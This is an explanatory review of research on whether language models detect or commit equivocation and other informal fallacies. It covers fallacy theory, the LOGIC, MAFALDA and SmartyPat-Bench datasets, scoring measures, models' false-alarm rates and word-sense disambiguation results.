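# Do language models commit or detect equivocation and other informal fallacies?

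## What is equivocation, and how can one tell that an argument commits it?

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses but works only if the senses are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* repeats a stock example: the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means the point where life stops in the first premise and the purpose of life in the second. Once a reader separates the two meanings, the premises no longer connect happiness with death.

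A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. AI companies expect their systems to do a growing share of alignment research. Some of this research consists of verbal arguments that no experiment can test, so a shift between two senses of "goal" or "optimise" could go uncorrected.

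### Arguments, validity and fallacies

An argument offers some statements, its premises, in support of another, its conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity depends on the argument's form. "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is mortal" is valid, and it stays valid whatever terms replace "men", "mortal" and "Socrates", as long as each replacement keeps the same meaning throughout. An argument commits equivocation when a term changes meaning between uses, though the wording still appears to follow a valid form.

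The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. A formal fallacy has a faulty logical form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives this example: some cats are tigers; some tigers are animals; so some cats are animals. Every statement in it is true, but the same form also leads from the true premises that some women are Americans and some Americans are men to the false conclusion that some women are men. An informal fallacy comes from an argument's content, wording or context, and not from its form alone. Begging the question, where a premise already assumes the conclusion, is an informal fallacy even though the argument is valid, because it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no new reason to believe it.

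Equivocation has features of both formal and informal fallacies. A standard syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms. Using one word in two senses adds a fourth term, so logicians call this the fallacy of four terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "All rivers have banks; all banks have vaults; so all rivers have vaults." The argument is plainly invalid when written with "river banks" in one premise and "financial banks" in the other. But writing it that way requires knowing that "bank" has two meanings, and that knowledge does not come from logic. Richard Whately, an early nineteenth-century logician, called such fallacies "semi-logical" because the fault is logical, but detecting it requires knowing the senses of the terms and something about the subject. Irving Copi later classified them as informal fallacies in his influential mid-twentieth-century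 textbook.

### A test for equivocation

One can test the argument "Only man is rational; no woman is a man; so no woman is rational" by reading "man" in the same sense in every premise, first as "human" and then as "male". If either sense makes all the premises true and the conclusion follow, the argument passes the test. If neither does, but mixing the senses makes every premise true, the argument equivocates.

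| Sense of "man" | "Only man is rational" | "No woman is a man" | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human being, in both premises | True | False | Yes |
| Male, in both premises | False | True | Yes |
| Human being, then male | True | True | No |

The table treats as true, for the sake of the example, that human beings are the only rational creatures. If the ambiguous word keeps the same sense throughout, the argument is valid but has a false premise. On the mixed reading, both premises are true, but the argument has four terms (human being, male, woman, rational), and the arguer would have to add that all human beings are male to reach the conclusion. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same pattern, in which the premises are false when the word has the sense that makes the conclusion follow, and the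 conclusion no longer follows when the word has the sense that makes them true.

Many arguments fail on every reading simply because they get a fact wrong, and the part about the mixture keeps them from being counted as equivocations.

The test also works on an argument in Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* that evils are good, because what needs to be is good and evils need to be. If "needs to be" means "is inevitable", the claim that whatever needs to be is good is false. If it means "is desirable", the claim that evils need to be is false. Aristotle saw that such an argument depends on assuming that the ambiguous term has a single meaning. He thought people miss the ambiguity because they cannot separate the term's meanings, and that the meanings of some terms, among them "unity", "being" and "sameness", are hard for anyone to separate. Textbook examples tend to use words like "bank",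 whose meanings are easy to separate. They are also very short, and Whately warned that a fallacy that would not fool a child when stated plainly may fool half the world when spread through a long book.

People can reject a bad argument without seeing what is wrong with it. The philosopher Lawrence Powers's 1995 paper *The One Fallacy Theory* discusses the argument that rivers run, that whatever runs has feet, and that rivers therefore have feet. Everyone rejects it, but Powers thinks many people do so only because they know that rivers have no feet, not because they have found the two senses of "run". When pressed, they may reject a perfectly good premise (perhaps rivers do not really run) or decide that logic is no guide to the truth. Similarly, a language model that labels an argument as bad because its conclusion is absurd may do well on silly examples but be of little use when the conclusion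 is in dispute. A model gives better evidence that it has detected equivocation if it names the ambiguous word, gives both senses and shows which premise needs which sense.

The test's weak point is its initial list of senses. A reader may overlook a sense and reject an argument that has a good reading, or invent a sense and see a switch in meaning where there is none. In philosophy, people also often disagree about whether a premise is true even after they agree on what it means. The test can then show only that no single reading makes all the premises acceptable to the person who is supposed to accept them.

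### Ambiguity, vagueness and related senses

A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has more than one distinct meaning. Ambiguity is harmless unless an argument depends on mixing the meanings. The argument "Banks lend money; whoever lends money takes a risk; so banks take a risk" contains the ambiguous word "banks" but does not equivocate, because it uses the financial sense throughout. Ambiguity can also lie in a sentence's grammar rather than in any one word. Logicians use the term "amphiboly" for a fallacy that exploits grammatical ambiguity, and they list it separately from equivocation.

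A word is vague when it lacks sharp boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bald" as an example of a word that is vague but not ambiguous, since it has one meaning and many borderline cases, and "bat" as one that is ambiguous but not vague. Vague words create their own puzzles, such as which hair must be removed from a beard before the man counts as clean-shaven, but these puzzles don't require a change of sense. A word can also be merely general. "Uncle" covers a mother's brother and a father's brother under one meaning, so someone who uses it for both is not using it in two senses.

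Polysemy is harder to handle. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) defines it as a word having more than one sense, though many writers reserve the term for related senses, such as those of "in" in "in a car" and "in trouble". Equivocations between related senses are probably the most dangerous. Readers soon notice a switch between a river bank and a lender, but smaller differences in meaning are easier to miss, and Aristotle already attributed part of the deception to them.

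Linguists have tests for whether a word has two meanings. One is to use the word once in both senses. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" would have to mean "not dark" and "not heavy" at once. Another is to check whether an apparent contradiction could be true. "That bank isn't a bank" has a sensible reading, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" has none. These tests work well on clear cases but much less well on words whose meanings philosophers dispute. Gilbert Ryle argued that "exist" has different senses because it would be a poor joke to say that there exist prime numbers and Wednesdays and navies, but other philosophers don't think it sounds like a joke. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, report the allegation that the tests fail for polysemy, the kind of ambiguity at issue in many philosophical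 disputes. Some scientific terms are also hard to classify. Physicists once took "mass" to refer to one property, but there turned out to be two, and it is hard to say whether the word was ambiguous all along or had one very general meaning.

Because these tests are so uncertain, an accusation of equivocation can be mistaken. Saul Kripke called it "the lazy man's approach in philosophy to posit ambiguities when in trouble", since anyone faced with a counterexample can protest that a key word has a special sense in it. He advised against positing an ambiguity without compelling grounds. The book chapter *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* reports that some writers go further and hold that fallacies are products of uncharitable interpretation. It replies that a modest principle of charity, together with attention to the text and its context, will show that some of the accused arguments,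 but not all, do not commit a fallacy. That seems right, and it fits the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rule that the burden of proof lies with whoever alleges the fallacy.

"Equivocation" can also mean an evasive answer, and research on language technology often uses the word this way. SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing systems, included a 2026 task on interviews with US presidents from 2006 to 2023, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes. The systems sort each answer into clear reply, ambivalent or clear non-reply, and then into nine finer types such as dodging or claiming ignorance. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) traces the task to theories of equivocation in political science, a literature in which politicians reply clearly to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews. An evasive answer need not contain an argument, and *AsymVerify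 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) notes that it can be strategically ambiguous without being false. Scores on this task are therefore poor evidence of whether a system can detect a word that changes meaning between premises. The textbook chapter *Clarifying Arguments* uses "equivocation" more loosely, for an unclear term itself. Its example is "liberty", which in Abraham Lincoln's discussion meant one thing to the slave and another to the slaveholder.

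### Disagreement over classification

Aristotle listed thirteen fallacies and put six of them, starting with ambiguity, in a group that depends on language. Copi kept a similar group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several other ways that later theorists have classified equivocation. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair group ambiguity with begging the question, as a problem with premises. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treat fallacies as breaches of the rules for settling a disagreement, and for them equivocation breaks the rule that wording must be clear. Douglas Walton counted it as a sophism, a tactic for getting the better of a partner in discussion. Powers holds that equivocation is the only fallacy, because a fallacy has to look like a good argument and only an ambiguity can make a bad argument look good.

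The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists 231 names of fallacies, some of which overlap, and says that their classification is disputed. So when a study asks a model to name the fallacy in a passage and accepts only one label, some of the answers marked wrong may just reflect a different way of classifying fallacies. Asking only whether a passage contains a fallacy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers also disagree about what a fallacy is.

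### How studies score a model

Most experiments on the simpler question report the same few measures. Suppose a model reads 100 arguments, of which 20 contain a fallacy and 80 are sound. It labels 25 as fallacious, 15 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of the real fallacies that it finds: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 67%. It is high only when both are high.
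- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that it wrongly reports as fallacious: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% in this example, but a model that never reported a fallacy would score 80%. Precision also depends on how common fallacies are in the material. If the same model checks 1,000 arguments of which only 40 are fallacious, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it will find 30 of them and raise 120 false alarms. Its precision drops to 20%, because only 30 of its 150 warnings are correct. Many test collections contain a far larger share of fallacies than careful writing does, so precision measured on them will overstate how precise a model would be on research papers.

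## Can models find and name a fallacy when they are asked to?

When researchers asked language models from 2024 and 2025 whether a text contained a fallacy, the models missed very few fallacies but also reported them in many sound arguments. They were worse at naming the type of fallacy than at detecting that something was wrong. There is little evidence on equivocation, because most test collections contain few or no examples of it.

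### How researchers build and label a test

A fallacy dataset is a collection of short texts with labels that count as the right answers. A widely used one is LOGIC, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2022 with texts from teaching websites such as Quizziz and study.com. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) describes it as 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly brief dialogues and short statements. One example, labeled circular reasoning, is the argument that the Bible is true because God exists, and that God exists because the Bible says so.

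Other researchers collected arguments that people had made in earnest. Saumya Sahai and colleagues took comments from Reddit in 2021, and Pierpaolo Goffredo and colleagues used televised US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. For CoCoLoFa (2024), crowd workers wrote 7,706 news comments with the help of a language model. Missci (2024) covers claims that misrepresent a scientific publication. Singh (2026) notes in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the faulty step in such a claim is often unstated, so a system has to work it out from the publication.

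Models can also write the texts. For *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Hong, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definition of a fallacy and a random noun, and asked for a one-step argument that committed the fallacy. Graduate students corrected its arguments and then repaired each fallacious step with as few changes as possible. This produced ten fallacious and ten sound steps for each of 232 types of fallacy, a total of 4,640.

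Usually two or more people label the same texts independently. Researchers use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa to measure how well the labellers agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labellers then discuss their differences until they settle on one label. Three experts who rechecked 50 of the steps that Hong and colleagues had collected reached an average kappa of 0.856 with the original labels, which is high, probably because each step had been written to fit one definition. Agreement on real arguments is lower. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.515 for the Reddit comments, and 0.46 to 0.60 on a related measure for the debates.

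A test of detection also needs sound arguments. LOGIC has none, so it can only show whether a model correctly names a fallacy that is already known to be there. In datasets that do include sound texts, the difficulty depends on how much those texts look like fallacies. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a recent competition, draws on the Reddit comments. It includes sound arguments, such as a legitimate appeal to an expert, each chosen because it resembles a particular fallacy. It also supplies a second version of every text, rewritten with knowledge of the label. In the sample entry, a commenter who has seen two Hondas break down calls the whole brand overrated, which is a hasty generalisation. In the rewritten version, the commenter insists that every Honda ever made is the same. The organisers are right to score systems that use the rewritten texts separately, because the rewriting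 gives away much of the answer.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

Jin and colleagues built a classifier that replaced the content words of an argument with placeholders and compared the result with a standard logical form for each type of fallacy. Papadopulos and colleagues object that a single form per fallacy cannot cover the many ways people commit it, especially when the error depends on context or wording.

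Hong and colleagues tested 19 models, mostly in November 2023. They showed each model one step at a time and asked whether the step was correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 87.7%, Qwen-14B on 81.5% and GPT-3.5 on 81.0%. They also showed the models only the fallacious steps and asked them to name the fallacy from the full list of 232. GPT-4 was right on 35.0% and GPT-3.5 on 17.3%, while most models stayed below 10%. A model can evidently reject an argument without being able to classify its error. Adding the definition of the relevant fallacy to the yes-or-no question barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and lowered that of most other models.

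Hong and colleagues point out that errors accumulate over a long argument. If a model judges each step correctly 87.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all five steps of a five-step argument correctly only about half the time. Some of the errors are debatable, though. One fallacious step said that people often see grebos (members of a British youth subculture) during rainstorms, that rainstorms cause floods, and that grebos therefore cause floods. GPT-4 rightly rejected it. It also rejected the repaired version, which concluded only that people can see grebos during floods. The dataset counts this as a mistake, but floods may well come after the rain has stopped, when people may no longer see grebos.

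MAFALDA, also from 2023, was a harder test on more natural text. Helwe and colleagues merged four earlier collections and relabelled 200 texts, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. They found fallacies in 137 of them. A model had to mark the sentences that contained a fallacy and choose among 23 types. GPT-3.5, the best of 13 models, reached an F1 of 62.7% for deciding which sentences were fallacious but only 13.8% for naming the type. On a sample of 20 texts, four volunteers scored 74.9% and 18.6%, while GPT-3.5 scored 33.8% and 3.4%. The volunteers worked mostly in data science and none was a native speaker of English, so others might do better. Still, their scores suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the task and its labels.

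In 2024, Fengjun Pan and colleagues tested how well language models classify fallacies "zero-shot", meaning without seeing worked examples first. Their best macro F1 scores (F1 averaged across fallacy types), as quoted by Papadopulos and colleagues, were 81.1% on the Reddit comments, 50.5% on LOGIC and 44.5% on the presidential debates. Models trained on labelled examples did slightly better on Reddit (83.2%) and much better on the debates (62.3%). Because results vary this much between datasets, a single fallacy classification score is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it came from.

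### SmartyPat-Bench and reasoning models

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025; AAAI 2026) wanted natural English texts that were harder than LOGIC's quiz questions for *Socrates or Smartypants*. They reviewed the 2,500 most upvoted of 251,052 posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions and kept 502 that contained a logical error. Two of the researchers labelled each post with every applicable error type from a list of 14. For example, they labelled "If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon?" as equivocation. For comparison, they added 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages.

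The study tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Three were reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before they answer: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. All nine found nearly every fallacious post but also raised many false alarms, and the reasoning models tended to raise more than the others. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, neither of which has a reasoning mode, had the best F1 scores for detection.

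Xu and colleagues think the reasoning models looked so hard for faults that they applied an unreasonably strict standard. For example, one sound sentence advised beginners to start with a flat board. Claude 3.7 called this an accident fallacy, the mistake of applying a general rule to cases where it has exceptions. Its reason was that the advice was too general, but that standard would make nearly all practical advice fallacious.

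The wording of the prompt may partly explain this result. It introduced the material as "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether each sentence contained one. A model that treated that description as true would keep looking until it found something to flag, and longer reasoning would give it more chances to do so. The difference between the two kinds of model was also not entirely consistent, since the reasoning model o3-mini came third for detection, about five points behind the leader.

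Reasoning models generally did better at naming the fallacy. For this task, Xu and colleagues let each model give a ranked list of fallacy types. A correct label in place *i* added 1/*i* points, and an incorrect one subtracted 1/*i*. If the only correct label is equivocation, the answer "equivocation, false analogy" scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the reverse order scores −0.5. Long lists usually lose points under this rule, and o3-mini, which scored best, also gave the fewest labels, with 1,139 for the 502 posts compared with 1,836 from Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. Shorter lists can't fully explain the reasoning models' advantage, because DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 while giving almost the same number of labels. Extra reasoning could plausibly help a model compare definitions when an argument has a real fault, but lead it to raise a technical objection when the argument has no fault.

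### Where false alarms come from

Singh's paper, from a student workshop in July 2026, shows that models can call many sound arguments fallacious even when they don't reason at length. Singh collected 150 fallacious and 150 sound arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore". Two Llama models judged the arguments without writing out their reasoning. The table gives the share of sound arguments that each model called fallacious.

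| Instructions to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| A plain yes-or-no question about whether the argument has a fallacy | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Four worked examples, two of them sound | 20.7% | 34.0% |
| Detailed instructions to answer "valid" or "fallacy" | 9.3% | 18.7% |

The models missed at most 2% of the fallacies under any of these instructions, so the wording of the request affected false alarms far more than missed fallacies. The larger model raised more false alarms than the smaller one every time. Singh suspects that the models flag assertive reasoning as a precaution. They could equally be answering "yes" because the question mentions only fallacies, as may have happened with the SmartyPat prompt.

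Singh's main experiment tested DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller language model. After training on CoCoLoFa, it reached an F1 of 86.2% on held-out comments from the same dataset. On the 300 new arguments, it classified 96 of the 150 sound ones as fallacious, a false-alarm rate of 64%. For instance, it flagged an argument in which someone cited studies on exercise and concluded that they should go to the gym more often. The model had apparently learned to associate words like "studies" and "therefore" with fallacies.

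To break that association, Singh added 703 pairs of arguments written by GPT-4 to the training data. The arguments in each pair are as alike as possible, but only one is fallacious. For example, one pair starts from the premise that a man has not eaten for 12 hours. The sound conclusion is that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one is that he must be a terrible guitar player. With these pairs, the false-alarm rate fell from 64% to 26.7%, and the share of fallacies found rose from 84% to 95.3%. The improvement is large, though it comes from a single training run. The model may also have learned a new shortcut, because in the examples Singh prints, only the fallacious version contains "must".

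These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary prose, since Singh searched for discussions where people were already arguing about fallacies and chose sound arguments that were difficult to classify. But even the lowest rate in the table could matter a lot where fallacies are rare.

### Naming fallacies with extracted patterns

Papadopulos and colleagues reported the highest recent scores on LOGIC in June 2026. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1. Given only a list of the 13 fallacy types, the models named the right one for 55.8% to 62.7% of the test items. Adding definitions changed little, much as Hong and colleagues had found for GPT-4.

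They then tried giving the models patterns typical of each type of fallacy. Llama 3.3 70B first explained why each training example committed the fallacy on its label. o4-mini then extracted a few recurring patterns from the examples and explanations for each type, keeping the connecting words and replacing the subject matter with placeholders. One pattern for the appeal to popularity is roughly "X must be true because many people believe X." With these patterns in the prompt, GPT-4o rose from 62.7% to 73.2% and o4-mini from 61.7% to 72.2%. When the prompt also included the most similar training example of each type, with an explanation, o4-mini reached 74.2%, the best result in the study.

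Some of this gain may come from learning how LOGIC's makers sort fallacies rather than from getting better at recognising bad reasoning. The results on the presidential debates suggest this. The LOGIC patterns slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy there, from 67.3% to 65.5%, while patterns extracted from the debates raised it to 74.1%. On the Reddit comments, however, the LOGIC patterns raised accuracy slightly, from 82.8% to 84.7%.

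Even the studies published in 2026 tested models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer models probably name fallacies more accurately. It is harder to guess whether they raise fewer false alarms, because more reasoning was associated with more false alarms on SmartyPat-Bench.

### Results for equivocation

Four of these studies say something about equivocation, or about fallacies of ambiguity as a group.

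| Study | Models | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 300 steps covering 15 fallacies of ambiguity | Told sound from fallacious steps 83.0% of the time; named the exact type in 40.0% of the fallacious ones |
| Helwe and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | 7 passages with the label equivocation | Used the label once in 200 texts |
| Xu and colleagues | Nine models of 2024–25 | Joke posts | Included the label for 51% to 89% of equivocations, 67% on average |
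| Papadopulos and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, 2025 | Probably a handful of LOGIC's 299 test items | Recognised none when matching patterns |

In 2023, GPT-4 was slightly worse at detecting fallacies of ambiguity than any of the other eight groups of fallacies tested. Among the five informal groups, however, it was best at naming ambiguity, so given that a step was faulty, it could often identify a word as the source of the fault. The results from MAFALDA and LOGIC are based on too few items to support any percentage. In a sample of 59 texts from Jin and colleagues' collection, the original labels included only one equivocation. Touché's eight types do not include equivocation.

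Only SmartyPat-Bench contains many equivocations. They are one of three fallacy types that together make up about 80% of its labels. DeepSeek R1 identified the most, at 89%, and Llama 3.1 405B the fewest, at 51%. But the models listed between two and four types per post on average, and an answer counted as correct if "equivocation" appeared anywhere in the list. The figures therefore measure recall, and a model that added "equivocation" to every answer would score 100%.

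The jokes are also an easy kind of equivocation, because everyone who gets the joke has noticed both senses of the word. In one, "cures" means "heals" for a patient and "preserves" for a salmon. Some of the jokes are not quite equivocations. One poster says a doctor told the couple they will have "a sun" and asks how to harness its energy. Xu and colleagues label this as equivocation and false analogy, but "son" and "sun" are two words that sound alike. Helwe and colleagues define the fallacy with an example that is closer to serious argument. A government admits to many credible reports of UFOs, and someone concludes that aliens have visited Earth. "UFO" means an unidentified object in the premise and an alien craft in the conclusion, and the two senses are closely related.

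Methods based on logical form can be expected to struggle with equivocation, because replacing a repeated word with the same placeholder hides its change of sense. With X in place of "banks", the argument "All rivers have X; all X have vaults; so all rivers have vaults" looks valid. Helwe and colleagues give a formal template for every other fallacy on their list, but for equivocation they write "no logical form". Papadopulos and colleagues put equivocation in a group of five types that depend on meaning and context. Accuracy on that group was on average 22% lower than on the more structured types.

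### When people disagree about the label

One objection to all these scores is that the labels are partly a matter of opinion. Helwe and colleagues discuss someone who argues that a candidate will win the next primary election because he won the last one. A reader could reasonably call this a false cause, since the two elections are separate events, or an oversimplified cause, since a past win does help a candidate but other things matter too.

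People also disagree about whether an argument contains a fallacy at all. Two people who independently labelled 60 of Singh's arguments agreed on 88.3% of them, a kappa of 0.77. One argument they disagreed about was "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist." One labeller saw a false dilemma that ignored agnostics, and the other saw a correct application of a definition. The argument is valid if "atheist" covers everyone who lacks a belief in God, but not if it covers only people who deny that God exists. It doesn't equivocate, because it uses the word only once, but it shows how an ambiguous word can make the labels unreliable.

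Datasets follow different rules about what can be a fallacy. LOGIC labels the sentence "People nowadays only vote with their emotions instead of their brains" a hasty generalisation. Under the MAFALDA guidelines, a generalisation on its own is not a fallacy, even if it is false, because it offers no premise for a conclusion. Fallacy types also overlap. In the "no true Scotsman" move, a person claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing, hears of one who does, and replies that he is no *true* Scotsman. One online taxonomy that Helwe and colleagues cite treats this as a kind of equivocation, which makes sense because the reply uses "Scotsman" in a narrower sense than the original claim did. LOGIC labels it "intentional fallacy", so a model that answered "equivocation" would get no credit.

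Helwe and colleagues respond by giving each fallacious passage in MAFALDA a set of acceptable labels, any one of which earns full credit. The set can include "no fallacy", in which case a model is not penalized for labeling no fallacy there. If a passage contains two separate fallacies, it appears twice in the answer key, and a model has to find both. Of the 203 fallacious passages, 65 have at least two alternative labels.

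Partial credit depends on how much of the text a model marks. Suppose the answer key contains one sentence and accepts either "ad hominem" or "appeal to popularity" as its label. If a model labels that sentence and another of equal length as ad hominem, its precision is 1/2, because only half of the text it marked is in the key. Its recall is 1, because it marked all of the text in the key.

The four volunteers agreed more with this key than with one another. Their average F1 for naming fallacies was 18.6% against the key, and at most 14.4% when one volunteer's answers served as the key for the rest. Part of that difference may arise because a key with more acceptable answers is easier to match. The method also cannot remove disagreement when people interpret a text differently. In the same 20 texts, one volunteer used the label "equivocation" five times, one used it once and two never used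 it, while the official key contained it once.

Papadopulos and colleagues found another sign that single labels are too strict. They had o4-mini list the five patterns that best fitted each LOGIC item. Its first choice belonged to the labelled type for 66.7% of items, at least one of its first two did for 75.1%, and at least one of all five did for 88.5%. In one item, a doctor defends a treatment because it has been standard practice in the department for years and everyone is satisfied. LOGIC labels this "irrelevant authority", which was the model's second choice after an appeal to popularity. Many readers would prefer "appeal to tradition", which LOGIC does not offer.

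### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A model can label a fallacy correctly without having found the fault. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tests of explanations to later work. Papadopulos and colleagues came closer to testing it when they asked models to write out an argument's logical form, match it to a pattern and only then name the fallacy. Given the sentence about people who vote with their emotions, o4-mini wrote the form "All A only do B instead of C", matched it to a pattern about generalising from a small sample and answered "hasty generalisation". The label was right by LOGIC's standard, but the form contains no sample. Papadopulos and colleagues report that models often skipped the matching and assigned patterns that clearly did not fit.

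A model can also make a fair criticism but give a label that doesn't match the dataset's. GPT-4.1 mini was asked to label and briefly explain the fallacy in an example about a person who had heard from a friend that anyone who sneezes more than three times has the coronavirus. It called this a hasty generalisation, because sneezing has other causes. LOGIC's label is irrelevant authority, so the answer counted as wrong.

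None of these studies scored models on whether they could name an equivocal word and identify which sense each premise used. Nearly all the texts were only a few sentences long, and the prompts mentioned fallacies or asked whether the reasoning was correct, so the studies cannot show whether a model would notice a fallacy in a long argument it was reading for another purpose.

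## Can models tell that a word is ambiguous or has changed its meaning?

To detect equivocation, a model has to know that a word is ambiguous and track its sense through an argument. The strongest models of mid-2026 choose the right dictionary sense of a word about 95% of the time, but weaker models often report a change of meaning between two sentences where people see none. Few or no tests seem to measure whether any model can track a word's sense through a whole argument.

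### Four abilities, one argument

In the argument "Every law has a lawmaker; the law of gravity is a law; so the law of gravity has a lawmaker," the first premise is plausible if "law" means a rule that an authority has enacted, and the second is true if it means a regularity in nature. Four abilities are relevant here, and researchers usually test them separately.

| Ability | What a model would have to do with this argument |
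|---|---|
| Listing senses | Say that "law" can mean an enacted rule, a regularity in nature, the legal profession or the police |
| Choosing the sense in context | Pick "enacted rule" for the first premise and "regularity in nature" for the second |
| Pointing out ambiguity unprompted | Mention that "law" has two meanings here, though the user only wanted a summary |
| Tracking the sense | See that the conclusion follows only if "law" keeps one meaning, and that neither meaning makes both premises true |

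Detecting equivocation means tracking whether a word keeps the same sense throughout an argument. A model that flagged every ambiguous word would wrongly flag "Every law has a lawmaker; the speed limit is a law; so the speed limit has a lawmaker," in which "law" has the same sense both times.

### Listing the possible meanings

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, using AmbiEnt, their collection of 1,645 pairs of English sentences. They counted a pair as ambiguous if different readings changed whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. This definition suits the study of arguments because it excludes ambiguities that don't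 affect what can be inferred. About 35% of the pairs were ambiguous, roughly a fifth of them because a word had more than one possible meaning.

Liu and colleagues told each model that a pair of sentences contained an ambiguity and asked it to rewrite the ambiguous sentence once for each reading. Crowd workers accepted GPT-4's rewrites for 32% of the pairs they checked. The other five models, all from 2023 or earlier, scored between 0% and 18%. Rewrites by linguists passed a similar check about 90% of the time.

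GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers about ambiguous sentences. Liu and colleagues showed it an ambiguous sentence and one of its readings, and asked whether the sentence may mean this and whether it can *only* mean this. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 answered that the sentence may mean either one, but also that it can only mean the first and that it can only mean the second. It had to answer "true" or "false" without any reasoning, so the result may understate its ability. But a model that treats each of two readings as the only one cannot reliably compare them.

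Two years later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, tested eight openly available models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. In one, a boy admires a *dujuan* on a branch, and *dujuan* can mean either a cuckoo or an azalea. DeepSeek-R1 explained the possible meanings best, but it gave only 39.7% of those the annotators had listed. Telling it that the sentence was ambiguous raised this to just 40.3%, so failing to look for a second meaning was not its main difficulty. Another model counted the matches, and its scoring may have been too strict, since by its count none of the eight models gave exactly the annotators' set of meanings for any sentence.

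### Choosing the right sense from a list

Models do much better when they are given the possible senses. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models 4,861 words in context, each with its list of senses from WordNet, a large dictionary database. GPT-5.5 chose the right sense 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, differences too small to rank them. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 6% of items that Fable 5's safety filter blocked.) GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 82.7%.

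Some of the remaining errors involve distinctions that experts also find hard. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 labels that versions of GPT-5.5 had mostly disputed. They changed 211 of the labels and dropped 56 of the items, often because they could not agree on a sense. For example, they changed the label for "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" from the activity of investigating to the written report, which all three thought was the correct sense. Selecting labels this way could have favoured GPT-5.5, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained almost as much from the corrections.

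When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that were very close, the three leading models scored 98.6% to 98.7%. These scores are less informative about equivocation, because a subtle equivocation may depend on the small differences in meaning that merging removes.

Errors also add up over a long text, as they do over the steps of an argument. If a paper uses a word ten times in the same sense, a model with 95.6% accuracy and independent errors will mislabel at least one use about 36% of the time, making the word appear to change sense. These false changes could be less frequent in practice, because a model might mislabel every use in the same way, and then no change would appear.

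The list of senses helps a lot, but a reader of philosophy or alignment research often lacks one. No dictionary is likely to separate the senses of "goal" that matter in an argument about AI systems. Sorting a word's uses into senses without a dictionary is a separate task called word sense induction, which *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) describes as still unsolved.

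### Saying that a text is ambiguous

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, tested whether models could still recognise ambiguity after small changes to a sentence. They expanded 40 ambiguous sentences into AmbAdv, a collection of 1,529 sentences, 671 of which are ambiguous. One of the originals is "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" preserves the ambiguity, but replacing it with a random word such as "book", or a rhyming one such as "gyroscope", removes it, because people don't see with books or gyroscopes. Other sentences contain ambiguous words or words that sound alike.

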